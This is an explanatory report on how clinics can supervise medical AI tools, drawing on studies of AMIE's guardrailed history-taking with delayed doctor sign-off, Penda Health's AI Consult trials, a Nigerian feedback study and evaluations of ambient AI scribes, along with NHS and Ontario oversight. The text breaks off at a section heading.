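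The dialogue agent takes the patient's history. It first asks broadly about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history, and updates a summary of the patient before each reply. Once it has enough information for a preliminary list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to help distinguish between them. It does not show the patient this list. At the end, it summarizes what the patient has reported, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

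The guardrail agent checks every reply for individualized medical advice before the patient sees it, using a definition and many examples in its instructions. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times to limit the patient's wait. Suppose the woman with a fever and a cough asks whether she has pneumonia, and the dialogue agent drafts a reassuring answer about bronchitis. The guardrail agent should replace this with a statement that the chatbot can't give a diagnosis and that a doctor will review her answers.

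The separate check is sensible because patients press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one despite its instructions. But it is not always clear what counts as medical advice. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE chats, they agreed on only 80% of them. The definition also covers any recommendation tailored to the patient, so a strict reading would forbid telling a breathless patient to go to hospital. A clinic therefore needs to write an explicit exception for emergencies.

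The note agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what someone has measured or observed), assessment (the differential diagnosis) and plan (what to do next). The agent writes the parts in that order, so the diagnosis builds on the recorded facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

The doctor reviews all of this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, so the doctor can check a doubtful statement in the note against the patient's own words. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

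### What happened in 60 simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors and 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to take a history by text without giving advice, then write a note and a draft message. Experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who or what had produced them, and another group of doctors rated the whole process.

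| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individualized advice during the chat | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Danger signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

These figures show only that AMIE can follow this set of rules at least as well as clinicians who are new to them. They do not show that AMIE takes better histories than doctors do in practice, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual task, and doctors in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis that they then discuss with the patient.

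Guardrailed AMIE did not withhold advice in every scenario, but its lapses seem to have been mild. The raters found no scenario in which it had definitely given advice. In one borderline case, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, one of the doctors told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood tests and that her dose needed adjusting, before the reviewing doctor had approved either.

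Missed questions about danger signs are a bigger concern. Each scenario had ten questions that could help detect or rule out a serious condition, and guardrailed AMIE covered fewer than two thirds of them on average. A good clinician wouldn't normally ask all ten either. But if a question wasn't asked, a doctor who reviews the transcript later won't find the answer there and would have to contact the patient. In interviews, the reviewing doctors said the system didn't give them enough ways to do that.

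Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from Tu and colleagues' earlier AMIE study, not from a direct comparison. The 40% also excludes time spent on consultations that the reviewing doctor requests. Doctors rejected 6.7% of the draft messages. If each rejection leads to a full consultation, the average time per patient is 0.6 + 0.067, or about 0.67 of a consultation, which reduces the saving to about a third.

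Even so, this takes much less of a doctor's time than live supervision, which requires a doctor to supervise without removing the appointment. But the doctors reported that reading and editing AMIE's notes took significant effort. The notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review.

### Edits that did not improve the diagnosis

The doctors' edits improved the quality of guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), made no difference in 43 (71.7%) and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty.

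Few diagnoses improved, partly because there was little left to improve. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 91.7% of cases. That doesn't explain why 13 diagnoses got worse. Some of those declines may be noise, since a draft that starts with a very high rating is more likely to move down than up when someone changes it and another doctor rates it again. The edits did somewhat better with the human clinicians' notes, which had more room for improvement.

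The reviewers and the raters may also have wanted different things. Many edits shortened the note, for example by removing the reasons for the differential diagnosis. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note, while a rater judging the diagnosis might want the reasons. Other edits added advice about when to seek more urgent care, which could protect a patient without changing the diagnosis. The reviewers' changes tended to improve the follow-up recommendations but made the choice of tests worse.

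Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewing doctors were consistently able to correct confabulations in guardrailed AMIE's notes. These confabulations occurred at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rate at which the clinicians misremembered what their patients had told them. One note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

Still, the result suggests that a doctor's approval does not necessarily make the output better. The raters thought that the reviewing doctor had made the right decision in only half of the guardrailed AMIE cases. In 43.3%, they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7% there was not enough information to judge. The reviewing doctors had no special training and were not treating real patients, so doctors in a clinic might do better, but they would also have less time.

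The study does not show that clinics should drop the review. Its 60 scenarios are too few to measure how often a doctor would stop a rare but deadly mistake, and preventing one such mistake could outweigh several slightly worse differential diagnoses. But reviewers can also do harm, and a clinic should count that harm among the drawbacks of review (d in the comparison e × c × s > d). To limit it, the clinic could ask reviewers for a short reason whenever they change the order of the diagnoses, and have a second doctor check a sample of those changes. Edits that only improve the wording don't need a reason or a second check.

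### Chatbots already working with clinician review

Some services fall between the two methods. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan that answers patients who choose to use it, except in high-risk conversations. Alan assigns every chat to a general practitioner, who must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply, or stop the chat and take over. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient.

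Unlike live supervision, the 15-minute rule lets the doctor do some other work, and it limits how long a wrong reply can go uncorrected. A patient who reads "this is probably bronchitis" and gets a correction ten minutes later is usually not much worse off. The rule works less well for instructions the patient may follow at once, such as taking another dose of a medicine. Alan also needs enough doctors on duty whenever Mo is available. Vedadi and colleagues criticize Mo's method for this reason, though they favor delayed sign-off partly because it avoids the problem.

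K Health, a virtual clinic, uses its chatbot only for the first interview. The chatbot drafts a differential diagnosis and treatment options. A licensed clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient directly. A physician reviews every prescription before it goes out. This resembles delayed sign-off, except that the clinician can ask the patient questions the chatbot missed.

ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends only the questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who agree on an answer by voting. This saves a lot of staff time, but it works only if the software can identify the questions it cannot answer. AMIE could not reliably recognize its limits in Boston, where Brodeur and colleagues found that its confidence rose during the chats but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was correct. A clinic should therefore not use a model's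 own confidence as the only way to choose which chats a doctor reads.

### Choosing the supervisor, the stop rules and the deadline

The supervisor needs the authority to overrule the chatbot, a way to reach the patient, and protected time. The Boston experience suggests that a clinic should not rely on the treating clinician to supervise unless the transcript arrives in the record system before the clinician prepares for the appointment. A separate supervisor costs more, but every chat in Boston had one. A trained nurse could probably recognize a distressed patient or a request to stop. Spotting a dangerous diagnosis is harder, and the Boston study provides no evidence on how well nurses would supervise because all its supervisors were doctors.

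A clinic may want to start with live supervision and change to delayed sign-off later, and it should decide in advance how many chats to watch first. If the supervisor watches about 300 chats without having to stop one, the highest plausible rate of chats that need to be stopped falls from 3% to 1%. At half an hour each, 300 chats take 150 hours to supervise, so a small clinic may prefer to start with delayed sign-off and a narrower group of patients.

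The four Boston criteria for stopping a chat are a good basis, but a clinic should add a fifth for patients whose problem falls outside the chatbot's scope. Two of the 114 patients in Boston had such a problem despite the screening, and a public service would have many more. The clinic also has to decide when the supervisor should take over a stopped chat, phone the patient or call an ambulance, and the supervisor should know this before the first patient logs in.

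Some problems cannot wait for a reviewer. The chatbot that underrated about half of the emergencies in the *Nature Medicine* test was ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a news service for doctors. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. But if a clinic's chatbot made the same mistake in the evening, a doctor who corrected it the next morning could be too late. A fixed rule therefore has to trigger the warning about urgent care during the chat.

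The table applies this to the woman with a fever and a cough, who answers the chatbot's questions at ten in the evening. The deadlines are examples that a clinic would adjust to its own staffing.

| Event | What the chatbot does at once | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| She reports getting breathless on the stairs. | It shows a fixed message about urgent care, with a phone number. | The on-call nurse gets an alert and phones her within 15 minutes. |
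| She asks whether she has pneumonia. | It explains that a doctor will answer and goes on with the history. | The doctor discusses it at her appointment. |
| She mentions thoughts of harming herself. | It ends the interview and shows a crisis number. | The on-call clinician phones her immediately. |
| Nobody has opened her case by nine in the morning. | It sends no diagnosis or treatment advice. | A named second reviewer takes the case before she arrives. |

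If the nurse does not answer the alert, it has to go to someone else within minutes, and the patient's screen must show what she should do without waiting for the call. A clinic with nobody on call at night should say so at the start of the chat.

Releasing the draft automatically when the deadline passes would be the worst choice, because the assistant would then advise patients unsupervised whenever the clinic was too busy to review its drafts. A safer default is to withhold the advice and tell the patient about the delay and how to reach a person.

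The clinic can prevent most missed review deadlines by limiting how many patients the chatbot accepts. The chatbot can interview fifty people in an evening, but a doctor who has two hours for reviews and needs ten minutes for each can sign off only twelve cases. Patients beyond that limit should get an appointment or a phone number instead of a chat that the doctor has no time to review.

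## Using an assistant that advises the clinician during the visit

When an assistant checks the clinician's own work, the clinician reads its advice while the patient is still in the room, so no cases queue up for sign-off. But the advice interrupts the visit, and clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue.

The best-studied example is AI Consult, which Penda Health built for its 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and often have no specialist to ask. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. She describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but an alert about his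 fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The clinician types the visit into the electronic record as usual, covering the vital signs and main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. When the clinician finishes typing in one field and moves to another, the system sends everything recorded so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. GPT-4o follows separate written instructions for each stage of the visit, which include examples of good and bad records. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

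| Colour | Typical treatment plan | What the clinician sees | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Complete and in line with guidelines | A check mark | 34% |
| Yellow | Acceptable, but the drug is not the first choice | A bell that the clinician may open | 54% |
| Red | A wrong dose, or a drug that the patient should not take | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | 68% |

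The last column gives the share of visits in which physicians who later read the record found a treatment error, by the colour of the final treatment check. The colours help indicate whether a plan has an error, but a third of the plans with a green check mark still contained one.

After acknowledging a red alert from AI Consult, the clinician can change the plan, which triggers a new check, or continue without changing it. AI Consult is therefore a supervised tool. Its advice appears only on the clinician's screen, so the patient never sees it. This helps preserve the normal interaction between patient and clinician, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

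### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts but did not show them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

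In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one avoided in every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it probably did not cause the difference seen here.

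The tool had much less effect in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in shadow mode. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that many clinicians did not realize how important these alerts were. The tool also responded slowly, so some advice arrived too late to use.

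Penda sped up the software and chose a respected clinician at each clinic to help colleagues use it. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their share of visits left in red compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. But the 10% of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

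Only clinicians with AI Consult got this coaching, so the 16% and 13% reductions reflect the combined effect of the tool and a management campaign. A clinic that buys similar software without the campaign may see results closer to the first month's. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the researchers.

Visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three of the seven, acting on an alert would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One concerned an infant who died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them,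 because the system was not yet recording acknowledgements and did not always display red alerts.

### No clear benefit for patients in the 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns something from an alert carries that knowledge to the next patient.

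Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither they nor the patients knew which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

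Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (plausible range 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures is misleading because the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Because of this reversal, the adjusted estimate is weak evidence that the tool helps.

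The records did improve. The six family physicians also rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several more specific measures did not improve, including correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

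Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harm. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit, so there is no device approval to support the safety claim.

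The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That rate is low for advice that a clinician checks, but Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so its clinicians would still receive unsafe red alerts every day.

The earlier, on-request version looked worse. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits and confabulations in 3.4%, often a wrongly expanded abbreviation or drug name. Penda's staff had found no harmful advice when they audited 100 cases of that version. At a rate of 7.8%, they would almost certainly have found some, so the two groups must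 have applied different standards. A clinic should therefore ask who judged a product safe, as well as how many cases they checked.

### Judging the advice by physicians who saw the patient

In both Kenyan studies, physicians rated care from the written record, which leaves out anything the clinician missed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then read a language model's feedback and wrote a second version. A physician at the clinic did their own examination of the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later judged both versions without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

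The health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. They said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a necessary drug, but unhelpful tests became slightly more common. The laboratory results were also mixed. The feedback removed some needless malaria tests but added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

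Three academic physicians then judged the plans for 59 of these patients from the records alone, with two rating each case. By their ratings, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians' ratings showed a reduction of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics gave more credit for changes to the treatment of high blood pressure. They may have been right, since they had more training, but the on-site physicians knew more about the patients and might have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

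The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About half (53%) would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were helpful by this standard, barely more than if they had chosen at random. Most of the health workers were also working beyond their usual role and would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. A doctor would probably reject more of the bad advice. All 36 Penda clinicians who answered a survey also thought AI Consult improved their care, but the Nigerian results show that users can approve of an assistant that leads to almost no improvement.

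### Why fewer rated errors did not reduce treatment failures

This is partly because treatment failures were rare. If AI Consult had cut them by 13%, as it did treatment errors in 2025, the 4,693 patients in the AI group would have had only about 12 fewer. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

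Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and such illnesses often clear up without treatment. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later did not feel better. Most of these errors therefore had no effect patients would notice within a week. Some errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, could do harm later, and a 14-day trial would miss that harm.

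Patient reports can even make bad care look better than good care. In the 2025 study, patients whose clinicians had prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate drugs (12.3%). They may have been satisfied simply because they left with medicine.

Ignored advice was also a factor. For the 1,000 red alerts in the trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of these, the clinician had disregarded some or all of the advice, since only 195 alerts were followed fully. The data do not show how many of those patients would have done better if the clinician had followed the advice.

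It is harder to tell how much the raters were rewarding fuller notes. Clinicians in the trial could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, and in the 2025 study their notes were about a fifth longer by the end. Ratings for the diagnosis, the plan and the note itself rose by almost the same amount, while prescribing for fever did not improve. These results and the Nigerian comparison suggest that fuller notes may explain some of the higher ratings. However, the difference was not only one of style, because the physicians in the 2025 study also found fewer inappropriate medicines.

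The evidence is strongest that failures are rare and that some illnesses resolve on their own, and both would limit the measurable benefit of any assistant in primary care. It is well documented that clinicians ignore some advice, but the effect on patients is unknown. The influence of fuller notes is plausible but unproven. A clinic that wants to know whether its assistant works should not rely on ratings of notes alone. It could also compare prescriptions with laboratory results, or have a second clinician examine a small sample of patients.

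### Choosing when to interrupt and how to record a refusal

Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. A clinician who has no question, like Njeri with the infant who had a cold, has little reason to press a button. Checks for dangerous errors should therefore run automatically, while general suggestions can wait until the clinician asks.

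Automatic checks can produce too many alerts. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts for missing history details that clinicians at Penda do not normally record, so the team relaxed that threshold. It also flagged children's visits for missing blood pressure readings that Penda does not routinely take. In one version, acknowledging an alert triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which could produce another pop-up.

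Written instructions to a language model set thresholds imprecisely. AI Consult's instructions call for yellow in one place and red in another when a patient has breathing symptoms and no recorded oxygen level. The woman with a fever and a cough could therefore trigger a quiet bell one day and a pop-up the next.

False alarms matter most when the danger is rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prescriptions conflict with an allergy and the software catches all five. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe prescriptions, the clinician sees about 50 false alerts and 5 real ones, and soon learns to dismiss them. If the false alarm rate is 0.5%, about half of the alerts are real. A clinic can measure the false alarm rate before launch by running the tool in shadow mode for a few weeks and having a clinician review the alerts it would have shown.

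Timing also affects whether a clinician accepts the advice. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda chose to run it when the clinician finishes a field, so that they can form their own view first and still change it easily. This works only if the clinician types during the visit. Some at Penda wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, and managers had to coach them to stop. The Nigerian health workers also formed their own view first, writing a complete plan before they saw any feedback. A later section covers experiments that test whether this order protects a clinician's judgement.

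Penda recorded refusals least well. A visit "left in red" could mean that the clinician missed the alert, dismissed it unread or refused it for a good reason. The share of such visits is useful for finding problems but risky as a target, because a clinician who wants a better ranking can follow bad advice or reword the note until the colour changes. The record should show that the alert appeared, when the clinician acknowledged it and why they refused it.

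Clinicians who report an error must be able to give the reason quickly. The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said at the end of the study that its feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect the workers reported so few because each report required an explanation.

GPT-4o, the model used in both Kenyan studies, is now well out of date, and current models probably give fewer bad suggestions. But a clinician can still read only a limited number of pop-ups in an 11-minute visit.

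### An alert for the penicillin allergy

AI Consult is instructed to mark known contraindications as red, so a pop-up should appear if the doctor in the fever-and-cough case selects amoxicillin despite the patient's penicillin allergy. But the listed inputs to its treatment check include no separate entry for allergies, so the model could detect the conflict only if someone had typed the allergy into the notes. If the scribe wrote "no known drug allergies", the check would probably come back green. Even a correct record might not be enough, since one of Penda's safety reports concerned the tool's failure to stop a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

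A fixed rule is more dependable than a language model for this task because it compares the class of the chosen drug with the patient's allergy list and gives the same result every time. The language model can still look for allergies missing from the list.

| Design choice | Setting for this alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On request or automatic | Automatic | A doctor who has forgotten the allergy will not ask about it. |
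| Severity | Red for hives or swelling, yellow for a mild stomach upset | Doctors are more likely to read a pop-up that they seldom see. |
| Timing | When the doctor selects the drug | The doctor has not yet sent the prescription or explained it to the patient. |
| Refusal | A reason from a short list, which the pharmacist also sees | A second person can question a dangerous refusal before the patient takes the drug. |

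The alert should contain the facts that the doctor needs to judge it, which is also what the FDA's test of independent review asks for. It might read:

> Amoxicillin is a penicillin. This patient reported hives and a swollen face after taking penicillin (history taken yesterday evening). Choose another antibiotic, or select a reason to continue.

The reasons might be "allergy testing has ruled this out", "the allergy record is wrong" and "other", with a line for details. If the doctor selects the second, the software should open the allergy list so they can correct it. Otherwise, the same false alert will return at the next visit.

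An empty allergy list needs a different solution, because it can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. A pop-up for every patient with an empty list would be one more alert for doctors to click away. The prescribing screen can instead require an entry in the allergy field before it accepts an antibiotic. The doctor then has to ask the woman about allergies, and her answer also corrects the record for her next infection.

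## Checking notes the assistant writes

An allergy alert depends on the patient's record, and in many clinics an ambient scribe now drafts part of that record. Clinics rely on the doctor to correct the draft before signing it. Most clinics buy a scribe to save time, and reviewing its drafts reduces that saving.

### From speech to a signed note

An AI scribe records the visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Some products also label each speaker in the transcript. The drafts often follow fixed headings such as "examination" and "plan".

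| Step | Typical error | In the fever-and-cough case |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Something never reaches the microphone. | The doctor hears crackles but does not mention them aloud. |
| Transcription | A misheard word or the wrong speaker | Her daughter says "I'm not allergic to anything", and the software attributes this to the patient. |
| Drafting | A dropped "no", an invented finding or an omission | The note describes a normal abdomen that nobody examined. |
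| Review | The doctor overlooks the error. | "No known drug allergies" stays in the note. |
| Signature | The note goes into the wrong record. | The doctor pastes it into the next patient's file. |

Drafting the note is the hardest step to check. A transcript only has to match what people said, but *For the record*, a September 2026 review, points out that someone writing a note must judge what is relevant and what they can safely leave out. The model can also misread context. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that the model might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. If a patient says "my neighbour thought it might be asthma", asthma could end up in their history.

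*Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, reports that clinicians have seen assistants record examinations that never took place. The fixed headings may contribute to this error, because most medical notes list normal findings after the word "examination".

### How often scribes make mistakes

Some of the worst results come from Ontario, where a public agency tested scribes before letting vendors sell them to health care providers under a provincial arrangement. Every vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. One invented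 statement, "no masses found", could lead a later doctor to stop looking for cancer.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each scribe makes mistakes. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times. The agency approved these scribes because accuracy made up only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

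*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight recorded consultations. It compared each summary with a human-checked transcript, and doctors rated how serious each error was. Omissions were the most common type of error. A summary by BMJ Future Health describes accuracy as high overall but very uneven between products. It advises clinicians to look for missing medicines and missing psychological and social details, and to be suspicious of plausible additions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six other primary care scribes and found omissions in all six.

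Even a low error rate can affect many notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a camera-equipped scribe in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. When the scribe's records were compared with a human's, 46 of 2,160 details (2%) were wrong, including eight drug names and eight strengths or forms. In one record, an allergy to prawns became "nil known". If errors were independent, a list of 20 such details would contain at least one error about 35% of the time (1 − 0.979^20 ≈ 0.35). The share would be lower if errors tend to occur together.

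The evidence from real patients is less precise. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Doctors who used a scribe said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and they reported one mild adverse event. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rate was probably higher.

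Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI and human scribes wrote notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children.

### What NHS England requires

NHS England divides the work of making scribes safe among suppliers, clinics and clinicians. The supplier must document the product's safety under the DCB0129 standard, add safeguards that keep its output within the intended use, and provide evidence of benefit in the relevant NHS setting. Suppliers on the national registry certify themselves. NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any product.

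Before the registry existed, a clinic would have struggled to do these checks itself. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a 2026 preprint, examined 121 scribes and concluded that clinicians might not be able to tell which ones met NHS safety standards. For 51 of the scribes, anyone who wanted to learn more had to contact the vendor or book a demonstration.

The clinic must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a list of hazards and assess the risks to patients' data. It should connect the scribe to its record system so that staff don't paste notes into the wrong file. It must also train staff and audit the notes, using data it collects independently of the manufacturer. The audit should cover patients with different accents, since scribes can do worse with some accents and with speech disorders. A clinic may run a pilot for up to four months, but this does not exempt the supplier from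 these requirements.

The clinician must check every note and correct it before it enters the record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for accuracy and calls for the check to be done soon enough to be meaningful. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who speaks the language may also need to check the note.

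### Telling the patient about the recording

In England, clinicians can rely on implied consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect a refusal. But in a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults that Healthwatch England commissioned in April 2026, 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about the scribe and ask for their consent. Refusals may still be uncommon, since fewer than 10% of patients in the UCLA trial declined.

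Fewer people in the poll would be comfortable with a scribe when discussing mental health (28%) or domestic abuse (23%) than at a routine health check (48%). If a patient withholds something because of the recording, reviewing the note cannot reveal the omission. Clinicians should therefore offer to switch the scribe off when a sensitive subject comes up.

NHS England's suggested wording for patients includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. Deleting it protects privacy but also destroys the best evidence of what the scribe left out. The guidance lets clinics keep recordings longer to monitor safety and accuracy. A clinic could keep a small random sample for its audits, provided it changes the wording to tell patients.

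### The argument for national oversight

The NHS in England uses 27 AI scribes, and The Next Web reports that nobody oversees them nationally. In March 2026, 41 members of the public discussed the rollout online and at a one-day workshop. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) reports that they wanted national bodies to check data security, staff training and the accuracy of the notes. Many also wanted regular audits and spot checks. The group was small, and a healthcare AI company, Newton's Tree, commissioned the exercise, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how many people share them.

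In July, Healthwatch England called for consistent national standards, including on how staff should check summaries and where patients can complain. One patient, a health professional, had found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and been told it was a typo.

On 29 July, NHS England and the device regulator, the MHRA, issued a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It confirms that some products that only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Users remain responsible for checking the output, and boards must check that training, incident reporting and monitoring are in place. The letter promises national help with adoption and a centre of excellence, but no national testing of accuracy.

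The Royal College of Physicians objected to leaving so much responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint, that the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they are not trained to assess.

The critics make a good case for central testing, since individual doctors can't measure a product's error rate and having hundreds of organizations test the same 27 scribes is wasteful. But Ontario's central test still approved scribes that recorded the wrong drug. A national test would need a minimum accuracy score. Clinics would still have to audit their own notes, because accents, specialties and microphones differ between clinics.

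### When a scribe starts to give advice

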